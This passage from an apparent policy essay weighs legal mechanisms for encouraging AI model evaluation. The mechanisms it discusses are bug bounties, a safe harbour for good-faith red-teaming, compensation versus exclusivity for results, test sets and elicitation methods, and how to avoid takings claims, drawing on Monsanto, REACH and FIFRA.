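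A bug bounty rewards the discovery itself by paying someone who reports a flaw. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) point out that Congress encourages bounties and legal protections for security research but has not done the same for AI safety research. They argue that companies discourage outside researchers by implicitly threatening to ban those who expose flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

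Both propose a safe harbour for researchers who test models in good faith. Unlike a data right, it would encourage testing by people who don't lose money when a model fails. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) acknowledges that developers will worry about their intellectual property, and that the definition of good faith may have to change as new risks appear. Outsiders' tests can't replace a developer's own tests before release unless the developer gives them early access.

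### Choosing a design

The best design depends on which part of an evaluation the law protects. The terms in the table are one possible set for each.

| | Results | Test sets | Elicitation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | A firm relies on them for approval of a modified version of the same model | An independent body runs the test on another company's model | A competitor agrees to license the method |
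| Length | One or two years | Until the test leaks or becomes too easy | Set by contract |
| Price | Equal share of the documented cost of evidence that still holds | A fee per model, based on cost | Negotiated |
| Exception for hazards | The regulator can use them against any model, free of charge | The body reports dangerous results to the regulator | The regulator can use the method to check other models |
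| Main weakness | Few firms need them | A poor test could become the standard | Competitors can copy it without anyone noticing |

Only the first column needs a new legal right. Compensation makes more sense than exclusivity for results, because exclusivity would let the original developer block modified versions of a model it had released for anyone to modify. REACH's equal share of documented costs is a better starting point for setting the price than FIFRA's arbitration. REACH's rule that firms pay only for the data they need would also matter, since a modified model's developer might be able to reuse three-fifths of the original evidence or almost none of it.

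Exclusivity over a test set would be worse because competitors would have to use other tests, which might be weaker, and nobody could compare the scores. A right over elicitation methods would be hard to enforce because a company can adapt a rival's prompts or tools in private.

A legislature could instead copy the paediatric programme. The regulator would specify a test that it couldn't otherwise require, and the developer would earn a reward whatever the result. But a reward that kept competing models off the market for six months would place a very large burden on their users. If Congress introduced licensing, the regulator could instead offer a faster review of the developer's next model. That would burden the public less, but it would also leave less time to find problems in a model that is probably more capable than the last.

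### Avoiding a takings claim

If developers must submit information in return for a benefit such as a licence, Musser recommends that the law not promise to keep it secret. The government can then publish it later if the public needs to know. This advice is based on *Monsanto*, in which the company's best claim rested on EPA's promise of secrecy. Musser is writing about disclosure laws, but the advice would also apply to a system that made developers submit evaluations and then published them or let others rely on them.

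The rule on data rights should be clear from the start, because a promise to developers is hard to withdraw. Hattingh (2026) argues in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that today's AI disclosure rules will shape what developers can reasonably expect in future. This is another reason to keep the term of any data right short.

Refusing to promise secrecy may not protect the government from a takings claim. Musser notes that some scholars think it defeats any such claim, while others think the government can't make a company give up its property rights in exchange for a licence. Their objection rests on the doctrine of "unconstitutional conditions" and is close to the one that failed in *Monsanto*. The objection would again be weakest for safety evidence that the regulator needs to judge the product.

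Musser's other main recommendation is to give developers a way to claim compensation without first going to court, such as arbitration. Massachusetts's tobacco law offered none, and the appeals court blocked it. A law with a compensation procedure is more likely to survive, because a court can send the company to that procedure instead of striking the law down. (Musser credits *Monsanto* with approving FIFRA's arbitration system, but that was *Union Carbide*.)

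The law would also have to specify who pays. If another firm relies on a developer's results, that firm can pay, as under FIFRA. If the government publishes an elicitation method and five competitors copy it, no single firm has asked to use it, so the money would probably have to come from the government. A state has particular reason to provide for such payments in its law, since the Tucker Act doesn't cover claims against states.

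Musser also advises governments to prepare to defend disclosure laws in court, where they might argue that states have more freedom to regulate property when protecting public health. But a government may not need to publish trade secrets. It can set a performance standard and check privately whether a model meets it, or require disclosure only to regulators, as Hattingh suggests for some information. Either approach can make developers test without giving them a right to sell the results.
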